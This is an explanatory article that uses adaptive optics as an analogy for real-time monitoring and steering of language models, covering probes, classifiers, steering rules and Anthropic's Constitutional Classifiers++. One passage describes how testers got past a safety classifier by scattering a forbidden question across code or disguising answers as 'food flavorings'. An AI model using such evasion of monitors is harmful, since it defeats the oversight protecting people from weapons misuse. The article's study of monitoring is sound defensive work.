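# Adaptive optics as a model for monitoring and correcting AI outputs in real time, and where the comparison fails

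## How adaptive optics works and how a language model is monitored

During an observation, adaptive optics removes the blur that the Earth's atmosphere adds to a telescope's images. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the incoming light, a computer calculates the opposite distortion, and a flexible mirror changes shape to apply it. The cycle repeats hundreds of times a second because the air keeps moving.

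Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar engineering problem. A model in public use produces text all day, some of it faulty, and its operators want to catch and correct the faults while the model is running. They use monitors that score the text or the model's internal activity, and mechanisms that block, rewrite or steer the output. Comparing the two systems is a teaching device, not an established theory of AI oversight. The comparison is useful mainly because astronomers have spent about seventy years working out quantitatively when a correcting loop succeeds and what makes it fail.

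### Why air blurs a star

A star is so distant that its light reaches the top of the atmosphere in flat wavefronts. A wavefront is a surface of equal phase, such as the surface that joins all the points of one crest. Light travels slightly more slowly through cold, dense air than through warm air. Turbulence mixes pockets of both, so some parts of each wavefront fall behind their neighbours. The wavefronts are therefore uneven when they reach the telescope, and their shape changes within milliseconds.

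A perfect mirror of diameter D focuses a flat wavefront of wavelength λ into a spot about λ/D radians wide. For the 200-inch Hale telescope in California, in green light, that is roughly 0.02 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Babcock (1953), in *The Possibility of Compensating Astronomical Seeing*, put the average width of star images there at about 2 arcseconds, which is some ninety times the ideal width. He put the size of the turbulent elements in the air at a foot or two. Light reaching a small telescope passes through about one of these elements at a time, so the image mostly wanders, while light reaching a large telescope passes through many at once, which makes the image wider.

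The usual measure of how bad the air is at a given moment is the Fried parameter, r₀. Smith, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Fried Parameter Estimation from Single Wavefront Sensor Image with Artificial Neural Networks*, define it as the width of a circular aperture over which the expected wavefront error is one radian squared. One radian of phase is about a sixth of a wavelength. The formula they give is

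r₀ = [0.423 k² (cos γ)⁻¹ ∫ C²(h) dh]^(−3/5)

where k is 2π/λ, γ is the star's angle from the point overhead, and C²(h) is the strength of the turbulence at height h. Typical values run from 5 cm at an ordinary sea-level site to 20 cm at an exceptional one. Because k enters squared and the whole bracket carries the power −3/5, r₀ grows as λ to the power 6/5. Air with an r₀ of 10 cm at 500 nanometres therefore has an r₀ of about 59 cm in the infrared at 2,200 nanometres. An 8-metre telescope spans some 6,400 independent patches of air in the first case and about 180 in the second, which is why adaptive optics is so much easier in the infrared.

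### Babcock's proposal

In 1953, astronomers had devices that kept a wandering star image centred, but they generally thought the swelling of the image could not be corrected. Horace Babcock, of the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories, proposed measuring how the light deviated at every part of the main mirror and feeding the measurement back to a correcting element.

The sensor was to be a rotating knife-edge at the telescope's focus. The blade blocks rays deflected to one side and passes those deflected to the other. A television camera tube behind it therefore records an image of the mirror in which the brightness at each point is proportional to the wavefront's slope there. Integrating the slopes along each scan line gives the wavefront's heights. The corrector was to be an Eidophor, a device for projecting television onto large screens, in which an electron beam deposits a pattern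 of charge on a thin film of oil covering a mirror. The charge dents the oil within a few milliseconds, and the uneven film bends the light in the direction opposite to its original deviation. Because the knife-edge was to sit behind the oil film, it would measure light that the film had already corrected.

Babcock estimated that 1,200 picture elements at 60 pictures a second would be enough, and then set out two severe limits. Correction would work only within a few arcseconds of the control star, now called a guide star, because light from farther off passes through different air. The star also had to be bright. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a star five magnitudes lower is 100 times brighter. A star of magnitude 14 would give the Hale telescope's sensor about 600 electrons per measurement, enough for one reading. Sharing the light among 1,200 elements requires a star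 7.7 magnitudes brighter, at magnitude 6.3. After losses, Babcock expected a working limit nearer 4 or 5, so the star would have to be visible to the naked eye. A bigger telescope would not help, because it gathers more light but also takes in more turbulent elements.

Adaptive optics hardware took decades to develop. *Adaptive Optics for Extremely Large Telescopes* (Hippler, 2018) dates the first experimental tests to the early 1970s. According to *Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* (2012), the US military commissioned the first practical system in 1982, on a 1.6-metre telescope in Hawaii, and the first astronomical instrument, COME-ON, followed in the late 1980s.

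### One cycle of the loop

In a modern system, the light first strikes a deformable mirror, a thin reflecting surface with a grid of small actuators that push and pull it into shape. A beam splitter then sends part of the light to the scientific camera and part to the wavefront sensor. The most common type of sensor uses a grid of tiny lenses, each of which focuses its own patch of the wavefront to a spot. If the patch is tilted, the spot shifts. The computer converts these shifts into actuator commands using a calculation called the reconstructor. The mirror moves, and the sensor's next frame records the remaining error, called the residual. Each new command is the previous command plus a fraction, called the gain, of the correction needed to remove the residual.

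This arrangement, with the sensor behind the mirror, is a closed loop. In an open loop, the sensor sits in front of the mirror and measures the raw distortion, so it doesn't measure the corrected result. The difference matters when a part is even slightly inaccurate. Suppose the wavefront error at one point is a steady 500 nanometres, the gain is 1, and a badly calibrated actuator moves the mirror only 80% as far as it should. In an open loop, the mirror removes 400 nanometres and the other 100 stays in the image. In a closed loop, the sensor measures the remaining 100 and the mirror removes 80 of it, leaving 20. The next cycle reduces the error to 4.

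When the loop is closed, the sensor measures only the residual error that the mirror failed to remove, so the residual alone makes the turbulence seem weaker than it is. Astronomers who want to know the turbulence's full strength have traditionally had to open the loop, which Smith and colleagues note interrupts an observation for seconds to minutes. Alternatively, they can add the past mirror commands back onto the residuals to reconstruct the uncorrected error.

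### How good the correction gets

Astronomers grade the result by the Strehl ratio, the peak brightness of the corrected image divided by the peak that a perfect telescope would produce. To a good approximation, when the errors are small,

S ≈ exp(−σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the residual phase across the aperture, in radians squared. No error gives a ratio of 1, and one radian squared gives 0.37.

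*First Light for the GRAVITY+ Adaptive Optics* (Abuter, Allouche and colleagues, 2025) describes a current system on the four 8-metre telescopes of the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Each telescope's deformable mirror has 1,432 actuators. The sensor for natural stars divides the aperture among 1,240 small lenses and runs at up to 1,000 frames a second. On a bright, magnitude 5 star, the team measured a Strehl ratio of 77% in the infrared, near 2,200 nanometres. The previous system never exceeded about 40%, even on the brightest stars in the best atmospheric conditions.

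A Strehl ratio of 77% corresponds, by the formula, to a residual of about half a radian, or 180 nanometres. In green light, 180 nanometres is more than two radians, which would leave almost none of the sharp peak. A Strehl ratio therefore means little without its wavelength. Correction near visible wavelengths must be finer and faster. *Wide Separation Planets In Time (WISPIT)* (2025) reports that MagAO-X, an instrument on a 6.5-metre telescope in Chile, exceeds 60% at 908 nanometres with 2,040 actuators and a loop running at 2,000 cycles a second.

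Babcock's brightness limit still applies. On a star of magnitude 12, the GRAVITY+ system reached only 11%. Its sensor slows to as few as 100 frames a second on faint stars to collect enough light, and at magnitude 13, the practical limit, each lens receives about five electrons' worth of light per frame. Abuter and colleagues attribute the limit to the amount of light per patch of turbulence, whatever the size of the telescope, which agrees with Babcock's arithmetic.

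### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the sequence so far, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a sampling rule picks one. The program appends that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, give an example in which a user asks for a flight to Boston and the model asks whether to book for the morning or the afternoon. The reply takes eleven passes through this calculation. During the tenth, the first nine tokens of the reply are fixed and none after the tenth exists yet.

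In each pass, the model first turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the sequence and adds its result to its input, and the vectors after the last layer determine the next-token probabilities. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They differ from the weights, the billions of parameters set during training, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131,000 of these activations for a single token. An engineer who runs the model can record all of them exactly, but working out what any of them means is much harder.

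### Monitors and interventions

A monitor is any mechanism that scores a model's output or activations for a fault while the model runs. The simplest kind is a text classifier, a model, usually small, trained on labelled examples to estimate, for example, the probability that a reply contains instructions for making a weapon. A second language model can do the same job using a written description of what to look for instead of a training set. It handles cases nobody labelled in advance better than a classifier does, but it costs more and takes longer. Both kinds read only text, so they don't need access to the main model's internals.

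A probe works from activations. It is a small classifier, often linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

ζ = W·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, and engineers fit W and b beforehand on examples in which they know whether the property is present. The reading ζ might measure the text's toxicity or sentiment. Linear probes rely on the hypothesis that models represent many such properties as directions in activation space. Experiments give this hypothesis considerable support but do not guarantee it.

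When a monitor's score rises, the operator's system can block the reply by withholding it or stopping it partway. It can also regenerate the reply by discarding the draft and sampling another, perhaps with different instructions. Or it can steer the model by changing its activations during the forward pass so that it produces different text.

Amo Alonso and Pavone set out a steering rule from earlier research that joins a probe to a correction in closed form. The operator chooses a permitted band for the reading. While ζ lies inside the band, the rule does nothing. When ζ exceeds the upper limit ζ_max, the rule adds to the activations the smallest vector that brings the reading back to the limit:

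u = (ζ_max − ζ) W / ‖W‖²

A toy case has two activations, W = (3, 4), a reading of 10 and a limit of 5. The squared length of W is 25, so u = −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the reading by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, to the limit. The rule applies the same calculation at one layer after another. In the experiments the article reproduces, it made Llama-3-8B's text less negative on a sentiment benchmark while the text stayed about as natural as before, and it slowed a simulated robot without lowering the robot's success rate. The algebra guarantees only the change in the reading. Whether the behaviour also changes depends on how well the probe tracks it, which has to be tested by experiment each time.

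These arrangements fit fairly well into the optical categories of open and closed loops. A classifier that withholds a finished reply is open loop, because nothing measures what happens next. Regenerating the reply and scoring the new draft does check the result, but the new draft is a fresh attempt rather than a repair of the old one. Layer-by-layer steering is most like the telescope's system, because the probe at each layer reads activations that already include the previous layer's correction.

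### Generative models as nested loops

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue more generally that a generative model is a set of nested dynamical systems, and that engineers can govern each of them by feedback while the model runs. A dynamical system here is a state together with a rule that determines the next state. They identify four axes. On the token axis, the model mixes information across the positions of the sequence. On the depth axis, the activations change from layer to layer. On the generation axis, the output grows, by one token per step in the kind of model described above. On the interaction axis, the model acts, a user or a piece of software responds, and the response becomes part of the next input. The systems are nested in that one step of generation requires a full run through the layers, and one step of interaction requires a full generation.

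They favour correction at run time because, they argue, acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list all of those in advance. They also point out that engineers learned to control jet engines and chemical plants long before anyone could describe them completely, by sensing a few relevant quantities and correcting those. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a few measurable quantities capture what matters. That is true of a telescope, where phase error is what blurs the image, but nobody has shown that it is true of honesty or harmlessness in a language model.

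The article acknowledges that much of this is still a research programme. It presents its contribution as a shared framework for existing techniques, and notes that every controller it surveys was designed and tested on one axis alone. Control is hardest on the interaction axis, where the controller can only insert a prompt or similar input and observe what the model does. One reported experiment used corrective feedback to control the formality of text written by Google's small Gemma3-4B model. Five turns of feedback could reach barely half of the possible range from at least 90% of starting contexts.

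### The parts side by side

Amo Alonso and Pavone use an analogy with aircraft. The telescope is a more specific analogy because its loop has separate parts with known jobs, and each part has at least a rough counterpart in a deployed language model.

| Part | Telescope | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Turbulent air | A misleading prompt, a flaw left by training, an unlucky sample |
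| Reference | The flat wavefront of a guide star | A written policy, labelled examples, a known correct answer |
| Sensor | Wavefront sensor | Text classifier, probe or second model |
| Reconstructor | Calculation from spot shifts to mirror commands | Step from a score to an estimate of what is wrong |
| Controller | Computer that applies the gain | Rule for when and how strongly to intervene |
| Actuator | Deformable mirror | Blocking, regenerating, steering |

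The two systems correspond only in part. Atmospheric turbulence arises outside the telescope, whereas many of a language model's faults come from the same weights that produce its good answers. The reconstructor is the part that most often has no counterpart in AI monitoring. In GRAVITY+, the sensor's 1,240 spots give the size and direction of the error in each patch of the wavefront, and the reconstructor calculates the mirror commands from them. A classifier score of 0.93 does not indicate how to change the text. A linear probe is slightly more useful because its weights W give a direction in activation space, but only for the one property engineers trained it on.

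## The sensor: turning a measurement into an estimate of the error

*Real-time Adaptive Optics with pyramid wavefront sensors* (Hutterer, Ramlau and Shatokhina, 2018) points out that no optical device measures the shape of a wavefront directly. A camera records only how much light reaches each pixel, so the sensor's optics must turn the wavefront's shape into a pattern of brightness, and a computer must work backwards from that pattern to the shape. Engineers who monitor a language model must similarly work backwards from its text and activations to the underlying fault.

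### The Shack–Hartmann sensor

The sensor with a grid of tiny lenses is called the Shack–Hartmann sensor. In 1904 Johannes Hartmann used a mask full of holes to trace light rays through a large telescope. In the late 1960s Roland Shack and Ben Platt replaced the holes with lenses.

A tilt of the wavefront across one lens moves that lens's spot sideways by

Δx = f θ

where f is the lens's focal length and θ is the average slope of the wavefront over the lens, in radians. Take a lens 0.2 mm wide with a focal length of 10 mm, and a wavefront that is 100 nanometres higher at one edge of the lens than at the other. The slope is 100 nm / 0.2 mm = 0.0005, so the spot moves 5 micrometres. The direction of the shift gives the direction of the tilt. Each lens yields two numbers, one slope from left to right and one from top to bottom, so the 1,240 lenses of the GRAVITY+ sensor yield 2,480 slopes per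 frame.

The computer then has to find a surface that has those slopes. To a good approximation the problem is linear:

s = Gφ + n

Here s lists the slopes, φ lists the wavefront heights at a grid of points, n is noise, and G is a matrix that describes the sensor's geometry. In the simplest case, each row of G subtracts the height at one point from the height at the next.

Suppose four points in a row have heights of 0, 30, 50 and 40 nanometres. The slopes between neighbours are 30, 20 and −10 nanometres per step. To recover the heights, the computer starts from an unknown height c and adds the slopes in turn, which gives c, c + 30, c + 50 and c + 40. Every value of c fits the slopes, so the standard method chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared heights, whose average is zero. The average here is c + 30, so c is −30 and the reconstructed heights are −30, 0, 20 and 10. The differences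 between the points are correct, but the original average of 30 nanometres is lost. This does no harm here because a uniform delay doesn't blur the image.

Noise spreads during this calculation. If the sensor reads the middle slope as 24 instead of 20, the reconstruction becomes −32, −2, 22 and 12, which is off by 2 at all four points.

A real two-dimensional grid has more slopes than heights, which helps the estimate. The four height differences around a square of four points must add up to zero. If noise makes the measured differences add up to 8 nanometres, no surface fits them exactly. Least squares finds the surface that minimises the total squared mismatch, ‖s − Gφ‖², which here means subtracting 2 nanometres from each difference.

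### Calibrating the sensor with the mirror

The controller needs actuator commands rather than heights. A matrix calculated from the design drawings would miss every small misalignment, so astronomers measure the matrix instead. They move each actuator in turn and record how all the sensor readings change, as *DO-CRIME* (2020) describes. Each push fills one column of the interaction matrix D. *SPRINT* (2021) treats D as the set of shapes that the actuators produce, as measured by the sensor. If c is the list of commands and n is the measurement noise, the readings are s = Dc + n.

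Shinde, Blind and colleagues (2026), in *The infrared unmodulated pyramid wavefront sensor*, use a common refinement. They apply each mirror shape twice, once with amplitude a and once with −a, and take

δS = [S(+a) − S(−a)] / 2a

The subtraction removes any constant offset in the readings. Their simulated mirror has 240 working actuators, but they calibrate 185 smooth patterns across the whole mirror, called modes, instead of individual actuators. The amplitude is 5% of the sensor's wavelength, or 70 nanometres.

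The reconstructor is an inverse of D, and a plain inverse can greatly amplify noise. Suppose two neighbouring actuators make almost the same bump. Moving the first by one unit raises reading A by 1 and reading B by 0.9, and moving the second raises A by 0.9 and B by 1. The correct commands are 5 and 5, which should give readings of 9.5 and 9.5, but noise changes the readings to 10.5 and 8.5. Solving the two equations exactly then gives commands of 15 and −5, so an error of one unit in each reading has caused an error of ten units in each command.

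This happens because the sensor hardly responds when the actuators move in opposite directions. Its readings change with a strength of only 0.1, compared with 1.9 when the actuators move together, so the inverse multiplies noise in the opposite-direction pattern by ten. A computer can find such patterns in any interaction matrix with the singular value decomposition, D = USVᵀ. The columns of V are patterns of commands, the columns of U are the patterns of readings they produce, and the diagonal entries of S, the singular values, are the strengths. The inverse is VS⁺Uᵀ, where S⁺ contains 1 divided by each strength, except that the engineer sets the entries for the weakest patterns to zero. In the example, that leaves commands of 5 and 5, but the mirror no longer corrects any real error that has the discarded pattern.

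Shinde and colleagues discard every mode whose singular value is below 10% of the largest, because that threshold performed best among those they tried. The number of modes that survive depends on the calibration as well as the hardware. In *On-sky demonstration of second-stage wavefront control with a photonic lantern* (2025), which used an optical-fibre device as the sensor, the singular values fell to 10% of the largest after three to eight modes, depending on the alignment and on how far the mirror moved during calibration. *A new calibration strategy for adaptive telescopes with pyramid WFS* (2018) describes how to measure the quality of an interaction matrix as an open question.

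### The pyramid sensor and its changing response

Several of the sharpest current instruments, including MagAO-X, use a pyramid sensor because it detects smaller errors than a Shack–Hartmann sensor does with the same amount of light. Roberto Ragazzoni proposed the pyramid sensor in 1996. Like Babcock's rotating blade, it derives from the knife-edge test that Léon Foucault used to check mirrors.

The telescope focuses the star onto the tip of a four-sided glass pyramid. Each face sends its share of the light in a slightly different direction, and a lens behind the pyramid forms four separate images of the telescope's aperture. Light from a flat part of the wavefront divides evenly among the four. Light from a tilted part falls more on one side of the tip, so the same point of the aperture is brighter in some images than in others. Fauvarque, Neichel and colleagues (2018), in *Variation around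 the Pyramid theme*, give the usual formula for the reading in one direction:

Sₓ = (I₁ + I₂ − I₃ − I₄) / (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)

Brightnesses of 30, 30, 20 and 20 give a reading of 0.2. A similar formula with the images paired differently gives the reading in the other direction.

This reading is proportional to the error only when the error is small. Once the light has moved completely onto one side of the tip, moving it farther doesn't change the reading. In the wave-optics model of Hutterer and colleagues, the readings depend on the sines of the phase differences between points of the wavefront. The sine of 0.1 radians is almost exactly 0.1, but the sine of 1 is 0.84 and the sine of 2 is only 0.91. Fauvarque and colleagues simulated, in red light, a pyramid calibrated with errors of 10 nanometres and found that its estimates were off by 5 nanometres when the true error was about 30. The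 usual remedy is modulation, in which a fast mirror moves the spot in a circle around the tip during each exposure. This widens the linear range, mainly for large-scale errors, but makes the sensor less sensitive.

There is a further complication, which is that the response depends on the residual the sensor is measuring. Engineers normally calibrate with a sharp spot on the tip. On the sky, the uncorrected part of the turbulence blurs the spot, and a given tilt then moves a smaller fraction of the light from one face to another. Astronomers call the ratio of the response on the sky to the response at calibration the optical gain. Shinde and colleagues calculate it for each mode as

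Gᵢ = ⟨δS_sky, δS_cal⟩ / ⟨δS_cal, δS_cal⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying the two sets of readings pixel by pixel and adding up. In their simulations of poor air, a conventional modulated pyramid working in visible light had optical gains between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, an error of 100 nanometres reads as 40.

A closed loop tolerates this to some extent, because the next frame measures whatever error remains. With a loop gain of 0.5 and an optical gain of 0.4, each cycle removes 20% of the error instead of 50%. The correction still converges, but it may be too slow for the moving air. One fix is to scale the readings back up. For an optical gain of about 0.5, *Polychromatic pyramid wavefront sensor with MKID technology for high contrast imaging* (2026) prescribes a factor of about 2. Scaling also multiplies the noise, and *Modelling Fourier filtering wavefront sensors for PSD-based methods*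 (2026) found that this increases the noise error dramatically. The factor must also change as the air does. *The focal-plane assisted pyramid wavefront sensor* (2021) proposes a second camera that records the blurred spot, so that the computer can calculate the optical gains from its images on every frame.

Shinde and colleagues instead moved the sensor into the infrared. A delay of 100 nanometres is about one radian of phase at 640 nanometres but less than half a radian at 1,400, where the sine is still nearly a straight line. In their simulations, optical gains rose to about 0.85 without modulation. On a 1.52-metre telescope in France, the infrared sensor achieved Strehl ratios about 1.6 times those of a conventional modulated pyramid. But the infrared sensor also ran twice as fast, and the team says the observations cannot separate the two effects.

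### How engineers fit a probe

The linear probe, ζ = W·h + b, has the same form as one row of a reconstructor. An astronomer finds the reconstructor's weights by moving an actuator by a known amount and recording the effect. Nobody can raise the harmfulness of a language model's reply by a known amount, so engineers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples instead.

They collect texts that people or other models have labelled, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. They run the language model on each text and record the activations h. A formula, σ(ζ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ζ)), converts the probe's reading into a probability p, and the training program adjusts W and b to minimise

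−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

averaged over the examples. A reading of 2, for instance, means a probability of 0.88. If the text was harmful, the penalty is 0.13, and if it was harmless, the penalty is 2.13. After each example the program changes W by a small multiple of (y − p)h, which moves the reading for that text towards its label. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016 as a way to study a network's intermediate layers.

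The resulting weights capture whatever separated the two groups of examples, including accidental differences. A probe that uses them can therefore fail on new kinds of input. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, struggled with long and multi-turn conversations.

In live monitoring, the probe has to score every token before the exchange is complete, but a label usually covers the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the readings over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token cannot raise the alarm. They also weight each position's penalty by the exponential of its averaged reading. If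 an exchange had just two positions, with averaged readings of −4 and 2, the weights would be 0.0025 and 0.9975. A low reading early in a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the total penalty, while a high reading anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

Better labels also help a monitor find where the harm is. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided long conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label every chunk. They then trained two probes of the same design, one on the chunk labels and one on a single label per conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests and the other scored 0.64. The probe trained on whole conversations was slightly better at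 detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95, even though it was poor at locating that harm.

Their final probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model reading the text, when both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. The probe still located harm only roughly, flagging 21% of the harmless chunks inside harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. Some of the chunks labelled harmless in the harmful conversations may have been mislabelled.

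### A deployed design: Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed account of a monitor built for public use. The monitor is designed to stop people from using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The first generation, from 2025, used one text classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

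Testers later found two ways round them. They scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it, or they had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the reply is unlikely to recognize a code set up in the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces it, reading each batch together with all the text before it.

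Reading everything twice with a language model is expensive, so the final design has two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout every exchange.
2. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's reading plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and a high enough score leads to a refusal.

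The probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Combining a probe with a text classifier also works better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

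The team ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second look, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to traffic for Claude Opus 4, a larger model, would add about 1% to the computation.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the stages of development using high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

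| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

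The final design clearly saves a lot of compute, but its gain in robustness is harder to judge. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attack queries, and they found one. They found two in the exchange classifier, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence of better robustness. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the team's own rebuilt version of that system, which refused 0.073% of the time. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

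### Signed errors and single scores

This monitor is impressive engineering, but it provides very little information for a correcting loop. It reduces all the activations and words it receives to one number, which triggers either a refusal or no action. This is the main difference between a wavefront sensor and most monitors of language models.

A wavefront sensor's readings determine the mirror commands, except for the few patterns it measures badly or not at all. If the wavefront is 80 nanometres too high at one point, the mirror has to remove 80 nanometres there, and nobody has to decide what a better wavefront would look like. A probe on a layer with 4,096 activations measures only one direction out of 4,096, so its reading doesn't determine the correction. The steering rule in the previous section picks the smallest sufficient change only because the reading contains no information about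 the other 4,095 directions.

The numbers also mean different things. A slope is proportional to the tilt of the patch, with zero meaning flat, while a classifier's score measures confidence. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 means that the text looks more like the harmful training examples, not that it is more harmful or needs a bigger correction. The alarm threshold has no natural position either, and Alfano and colleagues, like Cunningham and colleagues, set theirs according to how many harmless conversations they were willing to flag.

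Variation in a probe's response doesn't by itself make it worse than the pyramid, whose response varies with the air. But astronomers can use the equations that describe the pyramid to predict how its response will change and calculate a compensating factor. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how far a probe's readings will shift when users start asking new kinds of questions.

Current software offers a limited choice of responses to a probe's reading. *Undercurrent* (2026), a library for running probes on live models, supports two kinds of probe: inline probes, which can abort the generation, and asynchronous probes, which can only observe it.

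A probe can also return more than a single score. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) built one that indicates the right output. Each prompt contained a list of eight names, each paired with an action word, then a stretch of random tokens and a question about which word belonged to one of the names. The probe had a separate output for every possible word, so its reading picked out a particular word. On questions that the language models got wrong, the probe's accuracy averaged about 20 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed words. The correct pairing was often still present in the activations, although the model had produced a different word.

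The team then used the probe's answer as a target. Whenever it differed from the model's answer, they added a vector to the activations, pointing from the average activations for the model's word to the average for the probe's word. On a version of the task with six pairs, accuracy rose on all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average and 43 at most. But the intervention also made some correct answers wrong, between 3% and 36% of them depending on the model.

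This is close to what a wavefront sensor does, but it is hard to extend because it relied on there being one right word from a short list, which let the engineers train an output for each entry. A request for medical advice or a piece of software has no such list. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, by Roy and colleagues on hallucinations and by Basu and colleagues on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors that interventions then failed to correct. Their own results include a similar case. When they gave the steering method the correct word instead of the probe's guess, it repaired between 54% and 100% of the errors on seven models, but only 18% on the eighth.

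## The reference: knowing what the undistorted signal should look like

A wavefront sensor measures departures from a reference shape, so astronomers have to know what that shape is. For starlight they do, because the wavefronts are flat when they reach the atmosphere. Even for the nearest star beyond the Sun, the curve across an 8-metre mirror would be shallower than the width of a proton. Any bump the sensor finds in a guide star's wavefront must therefore come from the air or the telescope.

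The astronomer doesn't need to know anything about the target. If the target is a faint galaxy of unknown shape, the mirror removes the distortion measured on a nearby star. The galaxy's light came through almost the same air, so its image becomes sharp too. As Babcock pointed out, the guide star has to be bright and close to the target. Astronomers looking for planets have the easiest case because they can usually use the planet's own star.

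### The isoplanatic angle

Light from a guide star and a target reaches the mirror from slightly different directions, so the two paths are farther apart at greater heights. If the star and target are 10 arcseconds apart, their paths are half a metre apart at a height of 10 kilometres. That is several times the Fried parameter in visible light, so a correction measured from the guide star no longer matches the distortion in the target's light.

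The isoplanatic angle, θ₀, is the separation at which the mean squared difference between the two wavefronts reaches one radian squared. *Atmospheric Turbulence Profiling in the Lenghu Site Area Using MERRA-2 Data* (2026) gives the formula

θ₀ = [2.91 k² ∫ C²(h) h^(5/3) dh]^(−3/5)

with k and C²(h) as in the formula for the Fried parameter. The new factor is h^(5/3), which makes a turbulent layer at 10 kilometres count 46 times as much as an equally strong layer at 1 kilometre. A thin high layer can therefore shrink the angle considerably while hardly changing the blur.

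If all the turbulence lay in one layer at height h, dividing this formula by the one for r₀ would give θ₀ = 0.314 r₀/h for a star overhead. With an r₀ of 10 cm and a layer 3 kilometres up, the angle is 2.2 arcseconds at 500 nanometres. It grows with wavelength as r₀ does, reaching about 13 arcseconds at 2,200 nanometres. Real values are similar. *High Precision Astrometry with Adaptive Optics aided Imaging* (2010) puts the average at about 2 arcseconds in visible light and the upper end at 20 in the near infrared.

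Beyond the guide star, the correction decays according to a known law. At a separation θ, the added error is

σ² = (θ/θ₀)^(5/3)

which multiplies the Strehl ratio by roughly exp(−σ²). At half the isoplanatic angle the target keeps 73% of the guide star's Strehl ratio, at the full angle 37%, and at twice the angle 4%. The law is somewhat pessimistic, because it counts some kinds of error that don't blur the image or that the mirror was never going to correct.

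*Simultaneous Measurements of the Fried Parameter r_0 and the Isoplanatic Angle theta_0* describes a way to measure θ₀ using double stars. The loop runs on one star, and the drop in Strehl ratio from that star to its companion gives the angle. Two other instruments calculate θ₀ from measurements of turbulence at different heights. *On the comparison between MASS and G-SCIDAR techniques* (2013) compares their results from the same nights. Their averages were 2.07 and 2.11 arcseconds, although their minute-by-minute readings typically differed by about half an arcsecond.

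### Laser guide stars and the cone effect

Few targets have a bright enough star within such a small angle. Hippler estimates that an 8-metre telescope can correct a few percent of the sky using natural guide stars. Lasers can raise that to about 80%, depending on how much improvement counts as a correction.

The usual method uses a layer of sodium atoms that meteors leave high in the atmosphere. *Comparison of the performance of the Shack-Hartmann and Pyramid wavefront sensors* (Oyarzún, Heritier and colleagues, 2024) puts the layer around 90 kilometres up and 20 kilometres thick. A laser tuned to 589 nanometres makes the atoms glow in a spot about one arcsecond wide, which the telescope can place right beside the target. A laser star cannot measure the overall tilt of the wavefront, so astronomers still need a natural star for that, but it can be much fainter than one used without a laser.

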